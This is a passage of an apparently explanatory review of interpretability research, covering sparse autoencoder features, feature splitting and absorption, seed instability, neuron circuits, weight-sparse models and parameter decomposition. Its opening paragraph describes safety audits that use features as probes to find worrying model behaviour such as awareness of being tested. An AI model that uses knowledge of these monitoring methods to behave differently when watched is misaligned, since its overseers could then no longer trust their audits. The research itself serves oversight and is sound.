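A method that generates leads suits safety audits, since auditors don't know in advance everything that might be wrong with a model. Anthropic's usual procedure, which it described in June 2026, is to find transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and look for important features active in them. These features may point to a more general tendency, such as distress or awareness of being tested. Researchers can then use a feature as a probe to search other transcripts, or build an attribution graph to see what led to the behaviour.

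Choosing the features is the hard part, because even a short transcript activates far too many to read. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic's report on the model's capabilities and safety), researchers narrowed the list with contrastive prompts, which differ mainly in the property of interest, and kept the features that responded differently to them. Anthropic says that such workarounds have had mixed success and that studying transcripts through SAE features remains unwieldy, which is why it tried the turn-averaged SAEs described earlier.

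Discovering a behaviour and monitoring it may also call for different tools. Once an audit has identified a behaviour, researchers can collect examples of it. Results from Google DeepMind suggest that they should then train an ordinary linear probe and check whether it monitors the behaviour better than the feature that led them to it. An attribution graph can show what the model does with a concept, while a probe can show only that the concept is present.

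### What happens when a feature is deleted?

Using features to audit or edit a model assumes that the model's output depends on them. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption for the simplest kind of feature, one that responds to a single word and its variants, so there is little doubt about how to label it.

They deleted such features one at a time wherever each was active, and measured how this changed the model's score for the same word as the next token. For comparison, they deleted other features of similar strength from the same SAE. They tested 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of those layers, deleting the single-word features lowered the word's score significantly more than deleting the comparison features did.

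Many of the effects were small, though. In Gemma-2-2B with Google's public SAEs, the word's score fell by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. If no other scores changed, these drops would reduce the odds of the word by about 2% and 23%. A "necessary" feature here is one that makes a measurable contribution, and the model may still be able to produce the word without it. The test also covers only a feature's effect on its own word, but a feature for "cat" may matter more for predicting "purred" than for predicting another "cat".

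Features in early layers had little direct effect on the output, but deleting them disrupted later layers much more than deleting late features did. Editing an early feature may therefore have consequences that don't show up in its effect on one word.

The results also depended on the SAE. Cho and colleagues compared features for the same 627 words in two sets of SAEs trained on the same Gemma models, and deleting the features from one set disrupted later layers more. In Llama-3.1-8B and a related model, which had a third set of SAEs, deletion usually made little difference within the layer, where 96 to 98% of the words stayed within about twice their previous rank among the candidates for the next token. The difference from Gemma could come from the models as much as from the SAEs, a problem the comparison within Gemma doesn't have. Cho and colleagues advise anyone who edits or steers a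 model to repeat the deletion tests after switching to a different set of SAEs.

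## Are the features found by sparse autoencoders the model's own units?

Cho and colleagues got different results when they deleted features for the same words from two sets of SAEs trained on the same models. If both sets had found the features that the models use, the choice of set should have made little difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a *canonical* set of units as unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller parts). SAE dictionaries seem to fail all three conditions, and each failure affects the circuits that researchers build from their features.

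### Larger dictionaries have different features

One feature in a small dictionary often becomes several in a larger one, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64 text split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Splitting is harmless if a researcher recognises the parts, but it can change which nodes end up in a circuit. Suppose a single base64 feature has an effect of 0.3 on every base64 input, and we keep nodes whose average effect is above 0.2. If it splits into three features that each fire on a third of the inputs, each has an average effect of 0.1 across all of them. All three drop out, and the circuit is missing a step that the model still performs.

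Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only split old features or also add new ones. Using eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If a feature improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Features tended to improve reconstruction when their cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By that standard, 657 of the features in the 1,536-feature dictionary were new compared with the 768-feature one. One of them was a feature for the phrase "make sure", so a circuit built on the smaller dictionary couldn't have had a node for that phrase.

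Larger dictionaries aren't simply better, though, because some of their features seem to be combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features and use two for each object, such as "blue" and "square". A larger one can learn all nine combinations and use just "blue square", which the sparsity penalty favours because only one feature is active. If a later step depends only on colour, the six-feature circuit needs one edge from "blue". The nine-feature circuit needs three, from "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", but a graph of a single prompt might show only one of them, so we couldn't tell from that graph that the model ignores shape.

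To split such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. This *meta-SAE* rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 directions. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

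However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a feature may contain more than its listed parts. Even if we can break the "Einstein" feature into parts, the model may still use it as a whole, for instance to recall facts about him.

### When a specific feature absorbs a general one

Researchers can still find the features that splitting produces. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified a less visible problem they call *absorption*, in which a general feature stops firing wherever a certain more specific one fires. It happens when one feature implies another, as "this is the word *short*" implies "this word starts with S".

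Let S and T be directions of length 1, at right angles, for "starts with S" and "short". The model's activation on "short" is S + T. A later step reads off the amount of S to decide whether the word's first letter is S. Here are two dictionaries that both rebuild this activation exactly:

| | Separate features | Absorbed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "short" feature | T | (S + T)/√2 |
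| Activation of "starts with S" | 1 | 0 |
| Activation of "short" | 1 | 1.41 |
| Sum of activations | 2 | 1.41 |
| Contribution of "starts with S" to the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution of "short" to the answer | 0 | 1 |

The second dictionary has the smaller penalty, so training favours it. It only requires the encoder weights for "starts with S" to be S − T, which produce 1 for other words beginning with S and 0 for "short".

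In the model, the word leads to "starts with S", which leads to the answer. The circuit from the second dictionary skips the middle step for "short". If we ablate that dictionary's "starts with S" feature, the model can no longer spell "sun", but its answer for "short" doesn't change. We would probably conclude that the model has memorised the first letter of "short" separately, although it uses the same direction for both words.

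Chanin and colleagues found a case like this in Gemma-2-2B. One feature in a public SAE for layer 3 fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fires there instead. Its direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature disrupted the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

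Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, because it excludes cases where the general feature still fires weakly or several features share the absorption. Researchers still use the first-letter tests on new designs, such as the one in *Tree SAE* (2026), which is meant to learn hierarchies of features.

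A feature for a word's first letter is easy to check because we know the right answer for every word. We have no such answers for deception or bias, so a feature for either could easily miss some cases without our noticing.

### Same data, different seed

An SAE starts from random weights set by a *seed*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two 32,768-feature SAEs on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired features across the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

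Only 42% of the features were shared between runs. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features had very good descriptions, so a clear meaning doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same feature.

Earlier studies had found more agreement between training runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, and previous comparisons on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose note that those comparisons used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs. In their own tests, ReLU SAEs also shared a larger fraction of their features across seeds than TopK SAEs did, and small dictionaries shared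 a larger fraction than large ones.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a close match. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. This agreement is much higher than Paulo and Belrose found, but the dictionaries were smaller, the model was different, and only the decoder directions had to match.

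The stable features also contribute more to the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable features fire less than half as often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to compensate. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both. The most important nodes in a circuit are therefore more likely than the rest to reappear when the SAE is retrained. Descriptions of unstable features were also more often about fragments of spelling, with 39% containing the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

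Nor are the unstable features just noise. Individually they rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same subspace in every run. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's activity in some plane is (2, 1), and a later step reads the first coordinate. One SAE might learn features along the two axes, while another learns the same pair turned by 45 degrees:

| | Activations of the two features | Contributions to the later step |
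|---|---|---|
| Along the axes | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Turned by 45 degrees | 2.12, 0.71 | 1.5, 0.5 |

The contributions add up to 2 in both circuits. One has a single edge and the other has two, but they describe the same computation. If we treated the whole plane as one node, both SAEs would give the same circuit.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. Features that each had their own direction reappeared in almost every run, but 20 features that shared one plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They acknowledge that some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

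More training didn't eliminate unstable features. Their share levelled off at around 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features but explained less of the variance (83% instead of 89% at similar sparsity). A more promising approach was to pool the features from many runs, start a new SAE from the ones that recurred most often, and train it briefly. The new SAE was more stable and reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

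### Tests with a known answer

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations made from features they have chosen. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) put 16,384 features into 768 dimensions. Many of the features can fire only when a more general one does, and some tend to fire together. The researchers gave the SAEs 4,096 features because they assume that real SAEs also have fewer features than the models they are trained on.

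The test uses an F1 score to measure how well each learned feature detects the true feature it most resembles. The score penalises both false alarms and misses, and its maximum is 1. *Matryoshka* SAEs scored highest, at about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained on the right answers scored 0.97. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first part of the dictionary must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, which encourages general features. These SAEs reconstructed activations comparatively poorly overall. Matching Pursuit SAEs, another type, reconstructed them best but matched the true features badly.

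Every true feature in this test is a direction, as SAEs assume, so the failures of SAEs can't all be due to models storing information in some other way.

The results also depend heavily on the type of SAE and on how often each feature occurs. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, which packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them when all were equally common. A closely related type, BatchTopK, recovered only three features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43%, and the other three types recovered the 7 to 9% mentioned earlier. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, so a circuit is most likely to lack nodes for rare properties. (The percentages aren't comparable with the SynthSAEBench scores, which come from a different kind of data and a different measure.)

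Korznikov and colleagues also tested how much of an SAE's success on real activations depends on learning the right features. They trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with some parts frozen at random values, or kept close to them. These SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones on automated tests of their features' descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They did about as well at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language its people speak (0.73 against 0.72).

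The version that did best is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but each could still reach a similarity of up to about 0.6 with one of the model's own features. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the SAE explained only 0.58 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary SAE, and the editing score fell to around 0.6. Learning the directions clearly helps, but editing with a dictionary of 73,728 random directions still worked fairly well, so a successful edit is not enough to show that each feature involved is a unit of the model.

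### What the dictionary leaves out

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the SAE error that feature circuits keep as error nodes. They tried to predict this error from the original activation using only a linear map. This should work if the SAE just lacks some features, because a linear map can read a missing direction.

The map predicted about half of the error on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, although the share ranged from 15 to 72% across SAEs. The predictable part was smaller with larger dictionaries, as we would expect if they were adding missing features.

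As the dictionaries grew, the unpredictable half stayed about the same size in the middle layers, provided the number of active features didn't change. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each half, the one trained on the unpredictable half reconstructed its input less well and learned features that were harder to interpret. This half therefore probably contains fewer features that a bigger dictionary could find. Yet both halves affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so we can't ignore either.

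For circuits, this suggests that larger dictionaries will shrink the error nodes but won't eliminate them. Researchers may be able to explain some of the error using the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model, which predicted up to about 10% of it. That would at least give the error nodes some incoming edges.

### Features that curve

Some properties may not correspond to a single direction. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles text with a fixed line width. To start a new line at the right point, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens.

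Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents this count as a position along a curve in a space of a few dimensions. A family of learned features divides the curve into pieces. They compare these features to *place cells*, brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular location. The model then decides whether to break the line:

1. It adds up the lengths of the tokens to get a position on the curve.
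2. Attention heads twist the curve in a way that gives an estimate of the distance to the edge.
3. The model arranges its estimates at right angles, so that a simple linear boundary separates the cases where it should break the line from those where it shouldn't.

Interventions on the model supported this account. The researchers also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the count.

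Suppose a simpler curve, a circle, is divided among 12 features like the hours on a clock, and an attention head moves every position forward by three hours. Geometrically, this is one 90-degree rotation. In a feature circuit, it is 12 separate edges, from 1 to 4, from 2 to 5 and so on. Every edge is correct, but a graph of one prompt would show only one or two of them, and even the full list would leave out the rule they share.

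The number 12 is also arbitrary. A larger dictionary could divide the same circle among 24 features, and training with another seed could move the divisions. Curved features could therefore cause some of the splitting and instability described above. Bhalla and colleagues, in a 2026 study cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, similarly argue that an SAE can represent a multidimensional concept in several equally valid ways.

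Leask and colleagues mention another example besides character counts, a group of GPT-2 features whose combined activity forms a circle for the days of the week. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* describes SAE features in open models that are most active at particular positions in a line. It notes that automatic labels often miss the role these features play in counting.

### Does the structure come from the data or the computation?

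A more basic objection is that a learned feature might describe a pattern in the text that plays no part in the model's computation. An SAE learns from activations, which reflect the text as well as what the model does with it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, descriptions of the features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals. As a control, the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. They suggest that the random copies may score well because the text already has a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or because random layers strengthen or even create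 such structure. They do not settle which explanation matters more.

A little algebra shows how a random layer could preserve structure. Suppose each input is x = Dz, where z is a list of properties of the text, only a few of them active at once, and D contains a direction for each. A layer with random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

The list z hasn't changed, and only its directions are new. An SAE trained on Wx could recover the same properties, even though the layer has learned nothing. (Real layers also have non-linear steps. In small experiments that included a ReLU, Heap and colleagues found some evidence for both explanations.)

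The objection applies to connections too. If z contains a property such as "Monday", SAEs on either side of the random layer could each find a Monday feature, with a strong connection between the two. Ablating the first would even switch off the second. A chain of features with the same label is therefore weak evidence of a learned computation. We learn more from connections that change or combine features, such as those from Texas and "capital" to Austin. The next section discusses another response, which is to start from the weights instead of the activations.

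Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of the trained models fired on a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract meanings, while features in the random copies mostly remained tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. The usual scores didn't reflect this difference, but Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

Defenders of SAEs can also point to universality. Bricken and colleagues found nearly the same Arabic feature in two separately trained models, and other researchers have matched features across model architectures. But those who think that features come from the data would expect these matches too, since language models learn from similar text.

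Gerasimov and colleagues compared trained and random versions of GPT-2. Features of the trained model often reappeared with a new seed, while very few features of the random one did. Both versions had the same architecture, so the stable features seem to depend on something the model gained from training.

Causal tests provide further evidence. The California features changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", and we wouldn't expect features that only described the text to change the answer in such a specific, predictable way. Such tests can show that a direction affects the model's output, but not where one unit ends and another begins. The "short" feature passed its ablation test because it had absorbed part of another feature.

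Finally, a dictionary can be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose describe SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. How much the lack of uniqueness matters for a circuit depends on the claim. We can conclude that Claude identifies Texas as an intermediate step in answering "Austin" whether the dictionary has one Texas feature or five, as long as we group them. But the conclusion that a model has memorised the first letter of "short" depends entirely on how the dictionary divides up the activation, so we should check it with another dictionary or an ordinary probe before believing it.

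## Can circuits be found without learned features?

The way a dictionary divides up an activation would matter less if we could find circuits without a dictionary. Some researchers have gone back to the model's own neurons, some have trained new models whose neurons are easier to read, and others split up the weights instead of the activations.

### Choosing the right neurons

Marks and colleagues found that circuits for subject-verb agreement needed many times more nodes when built from neurons than when built from learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that much of the difference came from which of the model's internal values were counted as neurons.

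Earlier comparisons treated each entry of an MLP layer's *output* as a neuron. But the layer adds this output to the residual stream, so its entries need not mean anything individually, and a single active neuron can change nearly all of them. When Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the layer instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

Neurons still did slightly worse than SAE features. The researchers closed this gap by scoring units with *relevance patching* (RelP) instead of integrated gradients. Both methods multiply the change in a unit's activation by a gradient, but RelP takes the gradient through a simplified copy of the model that replaces each non-linear step with multiplication by a fixed number. The copy gives the same output as the original on the prompt under study.

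For example, Llama's MLP layers use the function x × σ(x), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At x = 2, σ is 0.88, so the function equals 1.76. Its gradient is 1.09, because σ also rises with x. Multiplying the gradient by x gives a contribution of 2.18, which is higher than the function's value. RelP holds σ at 0.88, so the contribution is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. It also freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators, as attribution graphs do.

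Each neuron in Llama also multiplies two numbers that both depend on the layer's input. If they are 3 and 4, the activation is 12, but the gradient method would attribute 12 to each, for a total of 24. RelP therefore halves the gradient at this step. The contributions then add up to the same total at every layer, and calculating them takes one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients.

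With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the agreement behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating them almost eliminated it. These neurons roughly matched the SAE features, whose circuits could also include error nodes. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

### Can people read a circuit of neurons?

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas-to-Austin experiment, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They set aside 12 neurons that were active on every input and found 257 others that contributed to the answer. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. The 23 neurons fell into the same kinds of groups Lindsey and colleagues had found with learned features, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

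Scaling a group's activations changed the model's answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. The researchers then tried 50 questions of this kind and adjusted just one of the "say a capital" neurons, which usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

A neuron can therefore represent a step that people recognise, and researchers can find it without training a dictionary. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. Even so, some of them fit their labels only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron is described as "words ending in 'un'".

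Llama's neurons can also take negative values, and the two signs often need separate descriptions. In one of the agreement circuits, the most important neuron just before the verb is positive for the English word "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns.

The size of a circuit measures how many units we need to keep, not how many meanings each unit has. The agreement sentences come from only four templates, so a neuron may have other meanings that don't show up in them, as with the heads in the names circuit. The edges are harder to read than the neurons. Starting from 1,000 neurons, the best method needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

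Their results undermine the claim that only learned features give small circuits. Their request that new dictionaries be shown to improve on neurons is reasonable, because neurons also need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

### Does a circuit belong to its task?

A circuit might reproduce a behaviour and still describe it poorly, either because it changes from one example to the next or because it consists of parts that the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for both problems in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, the names task and multiple-choice science questions.

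For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these examples. They then measured two things:

- *Consistency* is the share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit.
- *Specificity* compares two kinds of damage. If ablating a task's own circuit lowers its accuracy by 60 points, and ablating the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 35 points on average, the gap is 25 points.

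Circuits built from attention heads and whole MLP layers were consistent but not specific. Their median consistency was 88.6%, but the average gap was only 0.7 points, so ablating another task's circuit did almost as much harm as ablating the task's own. Circuits built from neurons showed the opposite pattern, with a median consistency of 3.9% and a gap of 29.4 points.

The high consistency of the larger units is less impressive than it sounds. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is 24 units, and on average 20 to 24 of them were MLP layers. The model has only 26 MLP layers, so the circuits for any two examples or tasks were bound to overlap.

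Li and Subramani found substantial overlap even between the circuits for addition and science questions, which suggests that two tasks can share parts without sharing a method. This complicates Merullo and colleagues' view that the names and colour circuits overlap because the model solves both tasks in a similar way. However, most of the overlap that Li and Subramani examined in detail came from MLP layers, whereas Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads.

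Learned features might be expected to combine the advantages of both kinds of unit. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B, using Google DeepMind's public SAEs for the residual stream:

| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 91–100% | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average units in a task's circuit | not compared | 2,242 | 226 |

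The features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Most of the gain in consistency came from addition, where it rose from 4% to 41%. A dictionary four times as large didn't help on the three tasks where it was tested.

The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, but much of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the units. They kept 10% of all neurons, about 24,000 per example, but only 10% of the features that had a non-zero score, about 1,100 to 3,100. The smaller feature circuits did have a similar effect on accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show how far the neuron circuits could have shrunk before they lost that effect.

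Low consistency may sometimes reflect how the model works. In the names task, ablating the 256 features that most examples had in common left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. A fixed list of units would miss those varying features even if every unit were perfectly labeled.

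Their results also show how much a circuit depends on the method used to find it. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units in both divided by the number in either. For the same task, circuits of heads and MLP layers found by RelP and by integrated gradients had an overlap of only 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56 when integrated gradients found both. The contrast between large and small units held with both methods, but anyone who lists the exact parts of a circuit should check the list with a second method.

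### Training a network to be readable

Instead of making sense of the neurons a model happens to have, researchers could train a model to have better ones. Bricken and colleagues gave up on doing this by limiting how many neurons fire at once, partly because of the example mentioned earlier, with one on/off neuron and four features that never occur together. If the four are equally common, the losses work out as follows:

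| The neuron fires for | Loss when on | Loss when off | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0, a quarter of the time | ln 3, three quarters of the time | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| Two features | ln 2, half of the time | ln 2, half of the time | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

If the neuron fires for one feature, the model can predict the token with certainty when the neuron is on, but three tokens remain possible when it is off. If the neuron fires for two features, two tokens always remain possible, which gives better predictions on average. Limiting activity doesn't remove this incentive to give the neuron two meanings, since the model has only one neuron to activate.

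In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections instead. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activity mildly, allowing one unit in four to be active.

A neuron with few connections has less room for extra meanings, because each meaning is likely to need its own connections. The researchers could also add neurons without adding non-zero weights, which reduced the need for several meanings to share a neuron. When they made a model larger in this way, its predictions improved and its circuits became smaller.

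They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a chosen level of accuracy with everything else ablated. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Ablating the circuits severely harmed performance, so the models needed them.

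The circuit for closing strings has just nine edges, and the researchers could describe it completely:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. This tells the model which mark to write.

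The four main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine that the task uses. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found the circuit from the weights alone.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. One bracket in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1, and two give 0.2, so a threshold between them separates simple lists from nested ones. But two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one.

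The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also fooled the sparse model by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. These are strong tests of the explanation because it predicted errors on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

However, sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the best commercial models, and had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Some neurons still had more than one meaning, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

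To study an existing model, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside it, with *bridges* that translate between the two models' activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the existing model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on colons at the end of a line had a weaker effect.

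These bridges reintroduce learned features. As the researchers note, each bridge is effectively a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's own activations. Unlike an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the sparse model must also compute with those features, using few connections.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Other researchers start from the weights of an ordinary model and look for the mechanisms directly. This approach, *parameter decomposition*, writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

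W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, v, from the incoming activations and writes another direction, u, to the output. We can split the matrix from the earlier example with cats and cars like this:

[[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]] = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] + [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]

The first matrix on the right connects cat to pet, and the second connects car to vehicle. Researchers usually find features with an SAE and then look for the connections between them. Here the order is reversed, and each connection comes with the directions at both of its ends.

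There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix, so the method needs a criterion that selects this one. It favors pieces that we can remove on most inputs without changing the model's output. When the input is a cat, the car piece contributes nothing, so we can remove it. If we had instead made one piece from the weights into each downstream neuron, we would need both pieces for either input.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*. Its pieces could span the whole network, so each one took as much memory as the model. *Stochastic parameter decomposition*, also from 2025, switched to the simple pieces shown above. Both worked on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then decomposed a small but complete language model, using a version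 called *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD).

### Testing every combination

In the stochastic and adversarial versions, a second network learns to estimate each piece's importance at each token on a scale from 0 to 1. Training makes these values as low as possible while requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same when each piece is multiplied by a number between its importance and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 therefore stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be set anywhere from off to fully on.

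Checking every combination would take too long, so the stochastic version picks the values of m at random. VPD also searches for the values that do the most damage.

Pieces that seem unimportant have to be switched off in different combinations, not only all together, because their effects can cancel. Suppose one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output by 3, so the model uses both.

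The same test discourages feature splitting. Suppose the method replaced the cat piece with one piece per breed, each able to produce the full response on its own. For each cat, using only the piece for its breed would give the right output. But the test also turns on the pieces for other breeds, which would make the response too strong.

The experiments support this reasoning. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of possible pieces from half to four times the number in their main experiment, and VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 of them each time. Transcoders used nearly all their features, however many they had.

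The pieces are not fully reproducible, though. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that when the same model was decomposed with different seeds, the matched pieces had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. So although VPD avoids splitting, it does not produce a unique set of units.

### What the pieces reveal

Bushnaq and colleagues studied a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. VPD found about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token. People and language models can label the pieces in much the same way as learned features. A language model judged the pieces about as coherent as transcoder features once the researchers ignored those of very low importance.

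Most pieces in the attention layers are spread across several heads. One pair of these pieces makes several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens. Removing one member of the pair greatly reduced this attention, while removing other pieces from the same matrix had little effect. Whole heads may therefore be the wrong unit of analysis, even for behaviours that seem to belong to a single head.

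The researchers also built circuits from the pieces. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. If the circuit only has to work with everything else switched off, six pieces are enough, and they form two easily understood pathways:

1. One carries information that the princess is female to the word "lost".
2. The other recognises "lost" as a verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

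With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, but it falls below 0.0005 when the method switches the other pieces partly back on in the most damaging way. A circuit that had to withstand this test needed 150 pieces, and even then the probability fell to 0.443. The six pieces can produce the right word, but they don't include whatever stops other parts of the model from producing a different one.

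Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many circuits found by other methods have the same problem, since those methods usually ablate everything outside the circuit at once. If so, small circuits of neurons or learned features may also leave out much of the computation. But they admit that a test can be too strict. The search for damaging combinations may find ones that do damage through chance interference between pieces the model never uses together, and nobody knows how strict the test should be.

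The decomposition itself fails the strictest version of the test. The KL divergence, which measures how much its predictions differ from the original model's, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging values and over 25 after 160 steps. Even without such a search, keeping only the important pieces left the model predicting about as well as it had 8 to 12% of the way through training.

### Editing the pieces

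Since each piece reads one direction and writes another, researchers can try to change what a piece does by replacing the direction it writes. Bushnaq and colleagues did this with a piece that is active at the start of text emoticons such as ":)". After the edit, the model tended to complete the emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

The researchers compared the edit with LoRA. Trained on 10 examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the edit did, but disturbed other text more. Trained on 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the edit did. The researchers had also picked a task that suited their method, so the experiment shows that such edits are possible but doesn't show that they are the best way to change a model.

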